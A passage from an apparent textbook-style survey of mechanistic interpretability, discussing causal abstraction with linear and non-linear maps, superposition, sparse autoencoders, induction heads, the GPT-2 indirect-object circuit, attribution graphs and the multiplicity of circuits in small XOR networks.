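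Their first task was a version of the four-shapes task in which a list of four numbers replaced each shape. The three-layer network was right more than 99 per cent of the time without interventions. With linear maps, two algorithms that compute whether pairs match fitted the early layers well but the third layer much worse. A researcher might conclude that the network represents these comparisons early, uses them, and no longer represents them by the third layer. With non-linear maps, the same algorithms fitted almost perfectly in every layer, which removed the evidence for that conclusion.

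They also trained maps on networks whose weights still had their random starting values. These networks cannot do the task, so they do not meet the fifth condition of the proof. In the best of five runs, the most complex map still reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80 per cent.

An algorithm that copies the first list and then computes the answer in a single step did not fit. Its accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent with all three kinds of map, the same as guessing between true and false. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm, since the layers seem to contain the information it needs.

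The other main experiment used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order the second time. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with a non-linear map, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy. It fitted the trained versions of the two smallest models less well, and Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' activations become harder for the map to use late in training.

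For the largest model, they repeated the test at different points in training. The model began to get the sentences right after about 3,000 steps. The most complex map fitted almost perfectly at every point, including before training began, so its fit did not show when the model learned the task. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

A perfect score with an unrestricted map is therefore almost no evidence that the network runs the algorithm, since the map itself can perform the algorithm's computation. This is a serious problem for the view that a network runs any algorithm that coarsely describes it. On this view, if any reversible change of variables is allowed, every network that meets the conditions runs every algorithm for its task.

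The obvious fix is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively appealing because the linear results closely followed the model's learning, but they say they cannot justify the intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself on the task, so they too may have supplied some of the answers. They would also miss anything the network encodes non-linearly, and the paper cites evidence that networks encode some information this way.

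Testing the map on new kinds of input is another safeguard. The non-linear map for the language models had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences. This suggests that it had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read their order from the model's activations. Such a test could reject many maps that only memorise, but passing it would not prove that the network uses the variable.

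Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to use linear maps when they have reason to think that a network encodes the relevant features linearly, and otherwise to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Either way, researchers need a view about how the network represents information, which Marr made part of the algorithmic level, before they can say which coarse descriptions of the network are algorithms.

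## Features compared with neurons

Many researchers describe what a network represents in terms of features. Researchers commonly place features at Marr's algorithmic level and neurons at the implementational level. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* supports this placement, since it counts the study of what activations represent as part of the algorithmic level. Vilas and colleagues instead put directions in activation space at the implementational level, alongside neurons. A feature can belong at either level, depending on what a researcher claims about it.

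### Five features in two dimensions

Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated properties polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains such neurons by superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space can have only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

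"Toy Models of Superposition" trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

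Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. Suppose only the first feature is present, with strength 1. Reading the two numbers along each of the five directions gives 1 for the first feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The 0.31 is interference from the overlap between directions. The network can remove it by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero, which leaves only the first feature.

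This fails if the first and third features are present together. Each then has a reading of 0.19, while the absent second feature has a reading of 0.62, so only the second remains after the subtraction. Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition happens in toy networks, but they say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real ones.

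A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features in a layer with two neurons. If the features' directions are perpendicular to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features. Because the directions do not overlap, a rotation separates the features completely.

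### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, in the hope of finding the directions of its features. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers $f(x)$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from the list:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

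The first step is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each entry of $f(x)$ is the activation of one latent, a unit of the autoencoder. A latent's encoder weights determine when it is active, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. The decoder directions form the dictionary, whose size researchers choose before training. They often call the latents "features", but it is an open question whether a latent matches anything the network itself uses.

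Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is lower when fewer latents are active or when they are active more weakly. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser description and a worse reconstruction. The decoder directions need a fixed length, because training could otherwise shrink the activations and lengthen the directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the description sparser. Some newer versions have no penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

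This loss does not depend on what the network's later layers do with $x$, so it favours accurate, sparse descriptions whether or not the network computes with their pieces.

### Different units at the same level

Moving from neurons to features is not a step up in organization, because a feature is not a larger part made of neurons, as an MLP is. A feature's direction in an MLP is usually a weighted sum of many neuron directions. But if we use an equal number of perpendicular directions as axes instead of the neurons, each neuron's direction is also a weighted sum of those. If a weighted sum contained the things it sums, the neurons and the new directions would contain each other, which is impossible.

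Some features are found in parts of a network that have no neurons. Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for directions that the architecture singles out, usually by applying a non-linear function to each one. The residual stream, on which researchers train many autoencoders, has no such directions.

Whether features are finer-grained than the activations they describe depends on what one counts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 49,152 latents on the residual stream of the smallest GPT-2. That is 64 times the number of entries in the stream. But only about 42 latents are active on a typical input, so the description of a single activation vector uses far fewer latents than the vector has entries.

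*Toy Models of Superposition* gives one definition of a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. A network in superposition then roughly simulates a larger network with one neuron per feature. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is slightly circular, but it was the one they had in mind. Under it, a researcher who switches from neurons to features is studying the neurons of an imagined larger network, and can ask the same questions about them as about the real ones.

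### What a larger dictionary does to features

When researchers train a larger autoencoder on the same activations, one broad latent often splits into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In an example that Leask and colleagues cite, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a latent for punctuation marks might split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general.

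Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones). They tested completeness and atomicity on eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents for layer 8 of the smallest GPT-2, and compared two more for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by moving latents into it from a larger dictionary. The similarity of two latents is measured by the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2, latents whose similarity to everything in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, so they added information. Latents above 0.7 tended to make it worse, because the dictionary then represented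 the same thing twice, so they had to replace their counterparts instead of being added.

The 1,536-latent dictionary had 657 latents with no close match in the 768-latent one. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. According to Shi and colleagues, adding all such latents to the smaller dictionary cut its reconstruction error by about 10 per cent. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing some information, as well as describing other information more coarsely.

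To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents, about four of them active for each direction. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's pieces and asked it to pick the latent's own description from five options. It was right 73 per cent of the time on a sample of 1,000, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

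The results on completeness are stronger than those on atomicity. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. Shi and colleagues also point out that the meta-SAE analysed only those directions and did not test how the network uses them. The "Einstein" direction may overlap with the "scientist" direction because Einstein was a scientist, but the network may still treat Einstein as a single item.

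Even so, the experiment shows that a larger dictionary does more than split broad latents into narrower ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, one for each colour and shape, and a blue square activates two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The "blue square" latent applies to fewer inputs than "blue", but it combines two simpler features instead of splitting one.

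Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit their task. They studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders, so a canonical dictionary may still exist at a size or with a method they did not try. But in current practice, the dictionary size chosen before training largely determines how fine-grained a feature description is.

### Pieces that come from the autoencoder

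Feature splitting could still reveal structure in the network if the network itself distinguishes commas from full stops. But Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data were two round clouds of points in a 100-dimensional space, so there were only two features to find. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two over a wide range of penalties. An autoencoder can therefore split features that have no finer structure.

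A related problem is absorption, in which a general latent does not activate on some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that this can lower the loss when one feature is a special case of another. Suppose one feature stands for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", and let their directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors.

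- With one latent for each feature, the word "short" activates both with strength 1, and the penalty is 2 (taking $\lambda = 1$).
- With absorption, a single latent has the combined direction $w_1 + w_2$. After scaling that direction to length 1, the latent is active with strength 1.41, which is also the penalty.

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so training favours the second. The latent that seemed to stand for "starts with S" now stands for "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'". Researchers who looked only at the inputs that activate it would miss the exception.

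Shi and colleagues report a real case of absorption in Gemma 2 2B. One latent identified words beginning with S fairly well but did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word activated instead. In a wider test on first letters, absorption became more common as dictionaries grew larger and sparser. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a more general condition mathematically. In the best possible dictionary, two features stay separate if switching one off leaves the possible values of the other unchanged. A general feature and its special case fail this condition, since a word that does not start with S cannot be "short".

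The latents an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. Runs that differed only in their starting weights shared just 30 per cent of their latents. Leask and colleagues had found that 94 per cent of latents had a close match in a second run, but they used a different model and only 3,072 latents. Their autoencoders also used a sparsity penalty, which Paulo and Belrose found to be more stable across runs than keeping the $k$ largest activations.

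Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that unstable latents, which change between runs, lie mostly in subspaces that recur, although the individual directions do not. Different runs can divide the same region of activation space along different axes. For unstable latents, a claim about the whole subspace is therefore more likely to hold than a claim about one direction. The researchers also found that stable latents carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction.

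Some representations may not divide into separate directions. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a language model that represents a count of characters as a position along a curve. Latents divide such a curve into short stretches, and a finer approximation needs more latents. A description of one latent gives the counts that activate it but omits the curve they lie on.

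### When a feature claim is algorithmic

A claim about a feature gives part of an algorithm if it meets three conditions:

- the direction stands for some property of the input or output;
- later computation uses the direction because it stands for that property;
- the claim specifies the step in which this happens.

Researchers usually label a latent by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and asking a person or a language model what they have in common. A convincing label is weak evidence that the latent's direction represents anything, and it does not distinguish directions that matter to the network from arbitrary ones. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues of BERT, an early language model from Google. Annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 80 per cent of the model's own coordinates and 82 per cent of random directions, but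 in only 14 per cent of sets of random sentences.

Changing the latent's activation gives better evidence. In a model from Anthropic, one latent responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. When researchers greatly increased its activation, the model brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* notes that such an experiment shows that the latent contributes to the output, but not whether other latents contribute as much. The experiment also doesn't show how the model uses the latent when processing ordinary text, where its activation is much lower.

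An effect on the output is not enough to confirm a latent's label. When researchers set the latent for "short" in Gemma 2 2B to zero, the model's score for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 relative to the average for wrong letters. No other latent had an effect above 0.5. But when they removed the part of the latent's direction that encodes the first letter, the effect disappeared. The spelling computation was using "starts with S", which the latent had absorbed, rather than the identity of the word, which is what the label describes.

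Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, start from how the network uses a feature instead of from the feature's label. They examine how each latent's direction interacts with the weights of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Some directions mainly raise the scores of related output tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "refrigerated". Setting such latents to zero changed the score of their main token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while the change for comparison latents was between 0.02 and 0.13.

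This meets all three conditions in a small way. The direction represents words about cold, and the step is the final matrix turning that direction into scores for those words. This description leaves out how the network determined that a word about cold should come next, which is most of what an algorithmic account would have to explain.

Other directions affect attention. A head computes its attention weights by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each position it could copy from. Liu and Deng looked for latents whose directions strongly affect the queries or keys of a head in the next layer, then set those latents to zero. For latents that affect queries, the change in attention was typically 43 to 2,161 times as large as for comparison latents, and for keys it was 9 to 37 times as large. The change itself could still be small, since the comparison latents may have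 almost no effect.

The intervention shows that a particular head uses the direction to select the positions it copies from, but not what property the direction represents. Liu and Deng note that a latent can have a precise role in attention without matching any recognisable token. In most layers of the Gemma models, latents clearly linked to tokens took part less in attention than the others. The easiest latents to label are therefore often poor examples of how the network moves information.

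A complete claim would combine the two kinds of evidence. For the sentence about the Colosseum, the claim might be that a latent represents "in Italy", a head copies this information to the last position, and a later MLP uses it to produce the capital. Researchers try to build graphs of latents that support such claims.

Neurons can meet the same conditions. In the network that adds modulo 113, each neuron in the cluster for frequency 14 supplies part of the cosine of a sum, which the output matrices use to score the answers. This is an algorithmic claim about neurons. Conversely, a list of the 768 numbers in a latent's decoder direction is an implementational description, just as a list of a neuron's weights is.

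### Representation as half of the algorithmic level

A defender of the common view can reply that these conditions are too demanding, because Marr's algorithmic level covers representations as well as procedures. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* divides the work at this level into semantic interpretation, the study of what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, the study of what operations it performs. Someone who discovers that a cash register stores numbers in binary has learned something at the algorithmic level, even if she does not know how it adds them.

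The reply is right that a feature claim can belong to the algorithmic level without specifying a step. Such a claim gives half of an algorithmic account, which is still a contribution. But researchers still need to show that the network uses the feature. The binary digits inside the cash register represent prices because the adding mechanism works on them. A serial number printed on the case is also a numeral, but it plays no part in the addition. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* itself warns that researchers can often predict a property from a network's activations even when the network does not use it.

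Testing how a network uses its features can also help determine how finely to divide them. Suppose a researcher has one dictionary with a latent for punctuation and a larger one with separate latents for commas and full stops. She can swap the comma latent for the full-stop latent and measure the effect on a later computation. If a head that detects the ends of phrases behaves the same after the swap, "punctuation" is specific enough to describe that head. If another part of the network predicts whether the next word needs a capital letter, the swap should change the result, and a description of that part needs the finer latents.

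Shi and colleagues describe a case in GPT-2 where such a test is needed. A two-valued property of a name's position in a sentence was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small and mostly separate set of prompts. They found no study showing whether those latents have distinct roles in the network.

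## Circuits, named attention heads and algorithms

To find out whether a latent has a distinct role, a researcher has to look at the parts of the network that affect it and the parts it affects. These connected parts form a circuit, and researchers often describe finding a network's circuits as finding its algorithms. But work on a circuit can produce three different results.

- Localisation identifies the parts that matter for the behaviour.
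- A causal graph shows which of these parts affect which others.
- An algorithm states what the parts' outputs represent, what each part does with its inputs, and in what order the steps happen.

For the sentence about the Colosseum, patching might show that one attention head affects the answer through one later MLP. The resulting causal graph, with two parts and one connection, would be the same whether the head passed information about the country or the landmark to the MLP, although these are steps in different algorithms.

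### A processor whose algorithm is known

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to the 6502, the processor in McClamrock's comparison of machine code and assembly language. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors while the processor started up three video games. They were looking for an answer engineers already know, which is that the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on numbers held in small stores called registers, and saves the result if the program asks for it.

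The wiring diagram was a complete map of which parts affect which. Sorting the transistors by their connections revealed some real groups, such as the transistors that hold a value from one step to the next, but not the cycle of fetching and decoding.

Jonas and Kording then disabled each transistor in turn, the equivalent of an ablation. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. It would be a mistake to call some of these 385 "Donkey Kong transistors", because transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and none is specific to a game. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs probably belongs to an operation that the other games do not use while starting up.

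Studying larger parts of the chip did not help. Jonas and Kording averaged the activity in regions of the chip and tested which regions' past activity helped to predict activity elsewhere. They found some real connections, but in one game they missed the effect of the accumulator, which collects the results of arithmetic, on the other registers. They also reduced the whole chip's activity to six signals. Some of these correctly matched the processor's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but this fell far short of explaining how the chip works. They conclude that localisation "at any spatial scale" is only a first step towards understanding.

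The study is weaker evidence against work on neural networks because its experiments were cruder than those interpretability researchers can do. Jonas and Kording recorded the chip only while games were loading, and they acknowledge that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation. They also think that someone who understood binary numbers and could control the inputs to part of the chip might be able to find an adder. Interpretability researchers can choose every input to a network and can replace an activation with its value from another run instead of destroying it.

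### What makes a head an induction head

Some attention heads are named for what they do. The best known is the induction head. If a text contains "blue kite" and later "blue", an induction head makes "kite" a more likely next token. Anthropic researchers described induction heads in small transformers in 2021 and examined them more widely in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022).

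Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise the score of the token it attends to. The tokens are random so that knowledge of common phrases cannot help.

Heads can meet this definition through at least two mechanisms, both of which need an earlier head.

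- In the mechanism that Olsson and colleagues found in small models, a "previous-token head" adds information to each position about the token before it. The position of "kite" then carries the information "comes after 'blue'". When "blue" appears again, the induction head searches for a position with this information, finds "kite" and copies it.
- In a mechanism called pointer arithmetic, of which they saw evidence in GPT-2, the earlier head works at the second "blue". It attends to the first "blue" and copies its position, say 12. The induction head moves this number forward by one, attends to position 13 and copies "kite".

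The crucial information is stored at "kite" in one mechanism and at the second "blue" in the other, so patching those two places could show which mechanism a network uses. The behavioural test cannot distinguish them, because in both cases the head attends to "kite" and copies it.

"Copy whatever followed this token last time" can therefore belong to two of Marr's levels, depending on which part of the network we are explaining. For the head, it is a computational-level description, and we can also say why the computation is useful, since phrases that occur once in a text often occur again. The two mechanisms are alternative algorithms for doing this copying. For the whole network, the same description is one step in the algorithm for predicting repeated text. The level of the one-column adder also depended on which part we were explaining.

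Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour because they could not work out the mechanism from the weights in models with MLPs. So in large models, the label is evidence of what a head does on repeated random text, but little evidence of how it does it. These heads may also do other things. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one induction head attended from a sentence in one language to the word that should come next in a translation earlier in the text. Another mostly attended to earlier examples of the right category when the text consisted of lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on the kinds of word in the line. Copying may be a special case of a more general rule that these heads follow, such as finding something similar and continuing in the same way.

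### Later tests of induction heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. For large models, they offered what they described as preliminary evidence, mainly that induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time in training.

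Ordinary one-layer transformers cannot form induction heads because no earlier layer supplies information about previous tokens. When the researchers let each head blend a position's key with the previous position's key, one-layer models improved sharply at in-context learning. The usual architecture therefore needs two heads, but a different design can do the same job with one.

Later ablation experiments had mixed results. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating all induction heads reduced two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to chance on an artificial sequence task. The performance of a model with 3 billion parameters dropped sharply but stayed above chance, and ablating the same number of other heads made little difference.

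*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined eight small models, each with a head that scored at least 0.87 on the attention part of the behavioural test, where a random head would score about 0.01. Ablating only the highest-scoring head clearly damaged in-context copying in three of the models but had little or no effect in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP in the same layer did as much damage or more. A high score therefore does not guarantee that a model depends on the head, although a weak effect could also mean that other induction heads compensated.

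The conclusion also depends on what "in-context learning" means. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that a different group, function-vector heads, matters most when a model must work out a task from a few examples in its prompt. The output of these heads seems to represent the task itself, and few of them are also induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had distinguished this kind of learning from the kind they measured, so both results can be correct.

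*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes language models with a built-in part for copying earlier text. These models copied random sequences better than ordinary ones but had only 4 induction heads on sequences of 128 tokens, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. They still needed to copy, but the built-in part did work that many heads would otherwise have learned to do.

### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

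*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tries to explain a whole behaviour. GPT-2 small usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification because "Mary" is the indirect object of the sentence. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, by an average of 3.56.

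Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards with a technique they call path patching. In ordinary activation patching, the new activation affects everything downstream, but in path patching it reaches a chosen later part of the model only by routes that pass through no other attention head. Researchers can therefore test the connections of a causal graph one at a time. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same grammar as the originals but with three unrelated names, none of them repeated.

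They found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. The main steps are as follows.

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it is. Induction heads attend to the token after the first "John" and provide a similar signal.
2. At the last position, S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") copy this signal from the second "John".
3. The signal changes the queries of the name-mover heads, also at the last position, so that they pay less attention to "John". They attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

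Separate experiments support the labels. To check that name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

They also tested whether the signal in step 1 carries the name "John" or its position. Patching the S-inhibition heads reduced the correct name's lead. Altering the position information in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads produced at least 88 per cent of that reduction, while changing the name but keeping its position produced less than 8 per cent. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore mostly pass on a pointer to the first "John" rather than the name.

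| Claim about GPT-2 small | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Three heads in layers 9 and 10 directly raise the score of "Mary" relative to "John" | Localisation, at the implementational level |
| Four heads in layers 7 and 8 affect the answer through the queries of those three heads | Causal graph, at the implementational level |
| The signal from the second "John" represents the position of the first | Algorithmic: a representation |
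| The name movers copy the name they attend to, after the signal has steered them away from "John" | Algorithmic: an operation and its place in the order |
| The network predicts the name that is not the subject of the last clause | Computational: the "what" |

Wang and colleagues do not discuss Marr's "why", but one answer is that writers rarely repeat a person's name to describe him giving something to himself. Avoiding the repeated name therefore suits ordinary text.

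The induction heads in this circuit show that a head's name may not describe its role in every circuit. They are named for a task in which they predict the next token, but here their output gives later heads the position where "John" occurred before. Wang and colleagues did not find out how the output comes to contain this information. Two previous-token heads influence the induction heads' keys, so GPT-2 seems to use the mechanism from small models as well as pointer arithmetic.

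Some circuit research does more than locate parts. Vilas and colleagues complain that many studies treat locating the parts as a full explanation, but they cite Wang and colleagues' paper as a good example of dividing a circuit into parts that each have a function. They are right about the paper, because its claims about the position signal, the copying and the order of the steps are algorithmic, and Wang and colleagues designed experiments to test them. A reader could not have worked out these claims from the list of 26 heads alone or the graph alone.

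Before describing the circuit, Wang and colleagues give a simpler algorithm: find all the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. They say that this algorithm is sufficient for the task and that the circuit implements it. But the circuit steers attention away from a position instead of removing "John" from a list, and this difference affects the predictions. If the sentence "Mary had a good day" comes between the trip to the store and the gift, both names occur twice, so the simple algorithm has no name to output. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" in about 77 per cent of such cases. When the middle sentence repeated "John" instead, it preferred the right name 99.6 per cent of the time.

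Analyzing the circuit helped Wang and colleagues find inputs that cause errors, but it did not explain why the model usually gets these sentences right. They write that they do not fully understand what happens in these cases.

### What the circuit leaves out

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the sentences with three unrelated names. The right name kept 87 per cent of its lead over the wrong one. They call a circuit faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole network, but recognise that faithfulness is not enough. A network may use two parallel circuits for the same task, and either one would pass the test alone.

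GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy, which ablation can miss, as Povich and Craver warned. Knocking out all the name movers reduced the lead by only 5 per cent, because eight "backup" heads took over. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the effects. The results were similar for most sets of heads, but for the worst set they could find, the leads differed by 3.09, most of the original 3.56.

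The account also omits the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left in place. When they removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could not do the task. The researchers also do not know why S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. With the kind of ablation Wang and colleagues used, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5 per cent of the prompts the model got right but on only 15.2 per cent of those it got wrong. When they replaced the outputs of the omitted heads with values from single prompts instead of averages, the circuit reproduced 40.6 per cent of the errors, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2 per cent.

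Errors can distinguish between algorithms that give the same correct answers, as Rumelhart and McClelland argued about human memory. A circuit that followed the three-step algorithm perfectly would never reproduce an error. Some of GPT-2's errors come from heads that the published circuit omits. Zhang and colleagues added 63 pairs to the circuit, each a head and a position in the sentence, and tested it on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same size did not do as well. In one case, the added heads changed what the S-inhibition and name-mover heads attended to, and the circuit then made the same error as the model, choosing "Courtney" instead of "Sara".

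The number of heads in a circuit also depends on the criterion. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs, swapped in from another prompt, would make the model give that prompt's answer. In GPT-2 small, this set had three heads, compared with 26 in the published circuit. Both numbers can be correct, because a few heads can carry an answer that many others helped to compute. Five other models with the same architecture, differing from each other only in their random starting weights, needed two heads each. Two heads in one network may perform the same step as three in another, so a difference in size does not by itself mean a difference in algorithm.

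### Grouping features in attribution graphs

The nodes in these circuits are attention heads. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, whose nodes are features. They first replace a model's MLPs with a transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has many latents, with few active at once, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing the input. They then run a single prompt and fix the attention weights at their values for that prompt.

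With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on the input to a later one is a simple product. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to feature $t$ on this prompt, then the total input to $t$ is

$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t} + \text{other terms},$$

where the other terms come from the tokens themselves, from constants, and from whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Each product is an edge of the graph, so researchers can calculate the edges without running a separate patching experiment for each. They discard the weak nodes and edges and keep the rest.

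The result can still contain too many features to understand, so researchers sort them by hand into "supernodes". For the Colosseum sentence, they might group features for Italian food, Italian cities and the word "Italy" under the label "Italy". If the three features contribute 2, 1.5 and 0.5 to the input of a feature that promotes "Rome", the supernode contributes their sum, 4.

Merging three features into one node makes the description coarser, and labelling the node adds a claim about what those features represent in this computation. Grouping features by meaning therefore moves the description towards an algorithm, but only if the features in a group do the same job.

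Grouping features can also hide steps. If one "Italy" feature is active at the token "Colosseum" and another at the last position, putting them in the same supernode hides the step in which an attention head moves the information between them. If an early "Italy" feature activates a "capital city" feature, which activates a later "Italy" feature, merging the two "Italy" features creates a loop. The graph then no longer shows the order of the steps, even though information in a transformer never flows back to an earlier layer.

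These risks are greater when features are grouped only by their meanings. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a system in which a language model groups features automatically. The system does not use the features' layers, token positions or effects on each other, which the paper lists as a limitation. People who group features by hand often work backwards from the output and use more of the context.

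Attribution graphs that hold attention weights fixed also do not explain how those weights are computed. In the circuit for names, the crucial step is the change in where the name movers attend. An attribution graph could show the path from "Mary" to the output, but not why the heads attended to "Mary" instead of "John".

Researchers can test a group of features by changing them all at once. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares labelled groups, called supernodes, with random groups of features in Gemma 2 2B, using questions that require two steps of recall. The feature swaps let attention vary, while the attribution graphs hold it fixed, and this mismatch may explain some of the failed swaps. The paper does not claim that its groups are the variables of the model's own algorithm.

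### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

Even when a circuit and its interpretation pass every test, other circuits or interpretations may pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

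Several combinations of simpler logical operations compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. Méloux and colleagues asked whether the standard tests would single out one such algorithm, and searched in both of the usual directions.

In the first search, they looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They removed every possible combination of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. They tried to describe each neuron in each circuit as a logical operation. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

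The number can grow so large because even a single neuron can have more than one reading. Suppose a neuron's activation is the average of its two binary inputs, so it is 0, 0.5 or 1. The neuron computes OR if 0.5 counts as "on" and AND if 0.5 counts as "off". Later neurons may rule out one reading, but often they do not, and the combinations multiply from neuron to neuron.

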